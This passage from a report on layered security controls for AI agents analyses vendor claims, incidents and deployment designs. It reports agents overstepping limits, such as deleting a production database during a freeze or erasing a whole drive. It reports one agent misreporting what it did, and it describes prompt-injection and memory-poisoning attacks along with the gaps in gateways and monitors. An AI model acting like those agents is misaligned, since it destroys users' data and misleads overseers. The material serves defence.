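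Microsoft also states in its comparison table that Portkey cannot see tool calls, but Portkey (2026) announced a gateway for MCP traffic on 24 March, nine days before Microsoft announced its toolkit. A buyer who relied on the table would have wrongly ruled out Portkey for controlling tool calls.

Other vendors use the list in similar ways. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* matches features of the company's Prisma AIRS product to OWASP's risks and calls Prisma AIRS the most comprehensive platform. A Palo Alto Networks product executive also endorsed the list in OWASP's press release. Vendors' involvement doesn't make the list wrong, but buyers can expect vendors to interpret it in favor of their own products.

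Even a fair count would be a poor guide to what to buy, because the categories overlap. *Package security problems for AI agents* (2026) found risks from software packages in all ten categories. In one of its examples, a fake tool server with a name one letter away from a popular one fits several kinds of attack at once. The importance of each category also depends on the buyer. A company with a single agent has little use for protection against forged messages between agents.

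### Four incidents

Incidents test a layer better than categories do, because you can check whether the layer would have received the step that caused the damage. Nobody has rerun the following cases with extra controls, so we can only infer what each layer would have done.

In 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system. According to Sotiropoulos's secondhand account, the agent had made up a maintenance task for itself and afterwards gave misleading answers instead of reporting the deletion.

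A tool-call gateway could have stopped this if the database command passed through it. The sample policy on Microsoft's home page for the toolkit denies any action whose type is "drop", "delete" or "truncate". But that rule depends on how the developer labeled the action. If the agent had one general action called "query", and the deletion was in the text of the query, the rule wouldn't match and the policy would allow the call by default.

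A content filter would have found nothing offensive in the command, and a schema validator would probably have accepted it as well formed. A model judge might have flagged it if its input had mentioned the freeze. The most reliable control would have been a database account that gave the agent read-only access to production data. An independent log would also have exposed the misleading answers.

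Sotiropoulos and colleagues use this case as their example of a rogue agent. Microsoft rates its coverage of that risk as full because a monitor quarantines agents that make too many calls, fail too often or keep trying to gain privileges. One successful deletion by an agent that already had permission would probably not trigger a quarantine.

In December 2025, according to Adversa AI's *OWASP ASI02* (2026), a developer asked Google's coding assistant to clear a project's cache, and the assistant deleted everything on the D: drive. Adversa AI sells AI security services, and its account doesn't include a log of the session.

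No attacker was involved, so an injection detector would have had nothing to detect. A sandbox that limited the agent to the project folder would have contained the damage, even if every other check had failed. A gateway could have enforced the same limit by checking the path, but only if the agent's shell commands went through it. Manual approval is a weaker safeguard here, given how often Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands.

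EchoLeak was a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot. An outsider could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot could leak the recipient's data without the recipient clicking anything.

An injection detector that scanned incoming email might have caught the instructions. Ordinary access control wouldn't have helped, because Copilot was using the recipient's permissions. To a gateway that checked one call at a time, the attack would have looked like an assistant doing its normal job of reading its user's email. Labels that track where data came from could have blocked the leak if the software checked the route by which the data left.

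NHI Management Group's *Agentic supply chain security is now part of identity governance*, citing the software company WorkOS, reports that a flaw at a company that hosts MCP servers could have exposed the credentials of more than 3,000 servers. It doesn't report that anyone stole the credentials.

A thief with those credentials could log in to the connected services directly, bypassing the filters, validators and gateways around the agent. Lifecycle governance helps by requiring credentials that expire quickly, permit only a few actions and are easy to revoke.

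### One platform or several tools

The hosting flaw also shows the danger of keeping many credentials in one place, which is one objection to buying all the layers from one supplier. Google's agent platform combines a gateway, a model judge and access controls. Microsoft's Azure AI Gateway manages access to both models and MCP tools. The networking company F5 sells a gateway that does the same and adds content filters.

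Supporters of integration want one set of rules and one log. SC Media's *One gateway to govern them all* presents F5's argument that separate controls give separate views of what AI systems are doing. If the office agent leaks customer details, an investigator working with separate products may have to match a filter's log, a database gateway's log and the chat service's records, each with its own name for the agent. An integrated platform can record all the steps under one identifier.

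F5 also claims that its gateway cuts token costs by 30% to 60%, but SC Media gives no test behind the figure.

A shared rule is also easier to keep up to date. If a company makes a chat channel public, someone has to change one list instead of three. The newsletter writer Paolo Perrone makes the same argument about spending limits in InfoQ's *Azure API Management Adds Dedicated AI Gateway Tier* (2026), and says most teams add these limits only after an incident. But an error in a shared list affects every check that uses it.

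In August, the preview of Azure's gateway had a more serious weakness, which was that an access key worked for every model and tool published on it. Microsoft recommended giving each application its own key, which makes it easier to revoke a single key but doesn't limit what a thief can reach. If the office agent shared a gateway with a payments agent, someone who stole the office agent's key could also call the payment tools.

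A company could avoid this weakness by running a separate gateway for each group of agents, though it would then have to combine the logs itself. A shared gateway can also avoid it by limiting a key to a short list of tools, which Tuskira's product supports.

Integration has mixed effects on reliability. Suppose each product works 99.9% of the time, and calls stop whenever a required check is down. An agent that depends on one platform loses about 0.7 hours a month. One that depends on three separate products loses about 2.2 hours, if their failures are independent:

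$$730 \times (1 - 0.999^3) \approx 2.2.$$

A single platform can reduce downtime for each agent, but when it fails, every agent in the company stops at the same time, or runs unchecked if the company lets calls through during an outage.

Lock-in is harder to measure. Microsoft changed the gateway's Azure resource type during the preview, and its *Migrate from the AI Gateway SKU to AI Gateway resource type (preview)* (2026) explains how customers can move to the new one. InfoQ's *Azure AI Gateway Reaches General Availability as a Standalone Service* (2026) reports that the service became generally available in November and that paid billing is due to start in January 2027, so early adopters had to build on it before they had final prices. Customers can export usage data to other companies' monitoring tools, but would probably have to rewrite their rules for another supplier's gateway.

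Open-source gateways reduce that dependence. In Tetrate's *Envoy AI Gateway Reaches v1.0* (2026), a project maintainer cites vendor neutrality as one of Bloomberg's reasons for contributing to the software. A company can continue to use the code if it changes suppliers. But it still has to keep the gateway running, and a gateway that all its agents depend on is still a shared point of failure.

Integrated products also rarely cover every layer. *From Azure Policy to APIM* (Thornton, 2026) uses one Azure product to control what teams may deploy and another to control what applications do afterwards. The architect Adolph White Jr., quoted by InfoQ, distinguishes governing AI traffic from governing the full lifecycle, and asks what happens to an agent's useful work if its run ends badly. An organization that buys a gateway still has to decide who tests the agent and who retires it.

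A company with one or two agents gains little from a platform's consistency, and a few rules in the application may be enough. With dozens of agents, keeping rules and logs in one place is probably worth some lock-in. Either way, the database and payment accounts should have their own limits, which still apply if the gateway fails or someone steals its key.

### Three deployments

Microsoft describes every layer of its toolkit as optional and says most teams use only policy enforcement and audit logging. It gives no data to support the claim about usage, and those two layers don't suit every agent. No study has compared complete stacks across the three deployments below, so these recommendations are inferences from the evidence on each layer.

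| Layer | Bot without tools | Agent that only reads | Agent that pays or changes production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter | Main layer | Injection detector on what it reads | Injection detector if it reads outside text |
| Validation | Make replies safe to display | Check quotations and links | Check each action against business records |
| Tool-call gateway | Nothing to check | Limit where requests can go | Main layer, denying by default |
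| Lifecycle governance | Owner, tests, spending limit | Read-only credentials that expire | Separate accounts, drills, fast shutdown |
| Approval of each action | Nothing to approve | Little use | For large or irreversible actions |

### A question-answering bot without tools

Suppose a shop has a bot that answers customers' questions from a fixed set of help pages. It isn't strictly an agent, because it can only write replies. The main risks are harmful, off-topic or wrong answers. A filter on its input and output handles the first two. Ideally, the shop tries the filter in inspect-only mode first.

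An injection detector is less useful for this shop's bot than for an agent that can take actions. The shop wrote the help pages, so they are unlikely to contain hidden instructions. A customer could manipulate the bot into giving a strange reply, but could do no more than that unless the prompt contained a secret, which it shouldn't.

The bot's replies need validation because the shop's website displays them. If the site treats a reply as page code, a script in it could run in the customer's browser. Ordinary code can prevent this by displaying the reply as plain text and allowing links only to the shop's own site.

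The shop's bot makes no tool calls, so it doesn't need a tool-call gateway. The shop needs someone responsible for the bot and a spending limit, which a model gateway can enforce. It should also keep test questions to rerun whenever the help pages or the model change. Those tests are the best protection against wrong answers, such as a promise of 60 days for returns when the policy allows 30. A safety filter will usually pass that answer because it is polite and harmless.

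If a developer lets the bot search company files that include personnel records, the bot needs the same access controls and data labels as any other agent that reads private data.

### A research agent that only reads

An agent that can only search the web and write a report can't delete a database, but an agent described as "read-only" may still have permission to change data. In an example from Sotiropoulos, poisoned output from a GitHub tool that lists repositories leads an agent to carry out other operations with its own credentials. If those credentials allow only reading, any attempt to change data fails, so the account's permissions should enforce the read-only limit.

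An agent can also leak data when it reads web pages, because the addresses it fetches can contain that data. The risk is small for an agent that reads only public pages, because it has little to reveal beyond the user's question. An agent that also reads internal files needs a gateway that limits which sites it can contact, or labels that stop it from contacting outside sites after it has read something private.

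An easy change that can reduce that risk is to have the agent do its web research first. The software could then remove the agent's web access before the agent opens any internal files. A hidden instruction from a web page might still distort the report, but the agent would have no open connection to send the files through. The finished report needs a check on who may read it, and the software that displays it shouldn't automatically load images or other material from outside addresses.

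An injection detector is useful because the agent reads so much text from strangers. False alarms do less harm than they would with a payments agent, since another page can often replace a dropped one. The agent should still list the pages the detector removed, so readers can tell if an important source is missing.

Validation can do a little to protect the report's accuracy. Code can open each cited page and check that a quoted sentence appears there, but it can't tell whether the agent drew a sensible conclusion from that sentence.

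Asking a person to approve every page would add little, because a research task can involve hundreds of requests that all look alike. A spending limit is more useful, since an agent stuck in a loop can run up a large bill before anyone notices. Rollback is of little use unless the agent keeps a memory between tasks, in which case the company needs a way to remove false entries. Sotiropoulos describes an attack on Google's Gemini in which planted text affected its answers weeks later.

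### An agent that can pay or change production systems

Suppose an agent reads suppliers' invoices and pays them. Here an injection detector can't be the main defense. If it misses 5% of attacks and an attacker sends 50 different invoices, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%,$$

assuming each invoice has an independent chance. The detector is still worth having because it can warn the company that someone is attacking.

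A gateway should deny payments by default and allow them only to accounts already on file for approved suppliers. It will then block payment to a new account number in an invoice, however convincing the invoice is. Changing the account on file should require a separate process that the agent can't start. Validation against business records can also compare the invoice amount with the purchase order and reject an invoice the company has already paid.

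A daily cap limits the damage when those checks fail. With a cap of €10,000, a fault that goes unnoticed for two days costs at most €20,000. Without the cap, an agent making one €500 payment a minute would pay out €720,000 each day. The bank account should have its own limit in case the agent finds a way around the gateway.

Large or unusual payments should require a person's approval, based on evidence that doesn't come from the agent. In one of Sotiropoulos's examples, an assistant relying on a poisoned memory tells a finance employee that a fraudulent payment meets company policy, and the employee approves it. The employee would have a better chance of catching the fraud if the approval screen took the supplier's name, the account on file and the purchase order directly from the company's records.

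For an agent that changes production systems, the equivalent limits are separate accounts for test and live systems, a sandbox for any code it runs, and a rule that covers only a few named operations. Backups matter more here than for payments, because a team can usually restore a deleted table but may not recover money from a stranger's account. The agent's credentials must not allow it to delete the backups.

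Lifecycle governance is worthwhile in both cases. The company needs to test the rules after every change and keep a log the agent can't edit. It also needs to practice shutting the agent down, because the longer a shutdown takes, the more the company can lose.

A general filter for violent or sexual content would add little to an internal invoice agent, and it could interrupt legitimate work, for instance at a company that buys medical supplies. A second model judge is also a poor early purchase. The money would probably be better spent on someone to keep the supplier list accurate, since the most important rule depends on that list.
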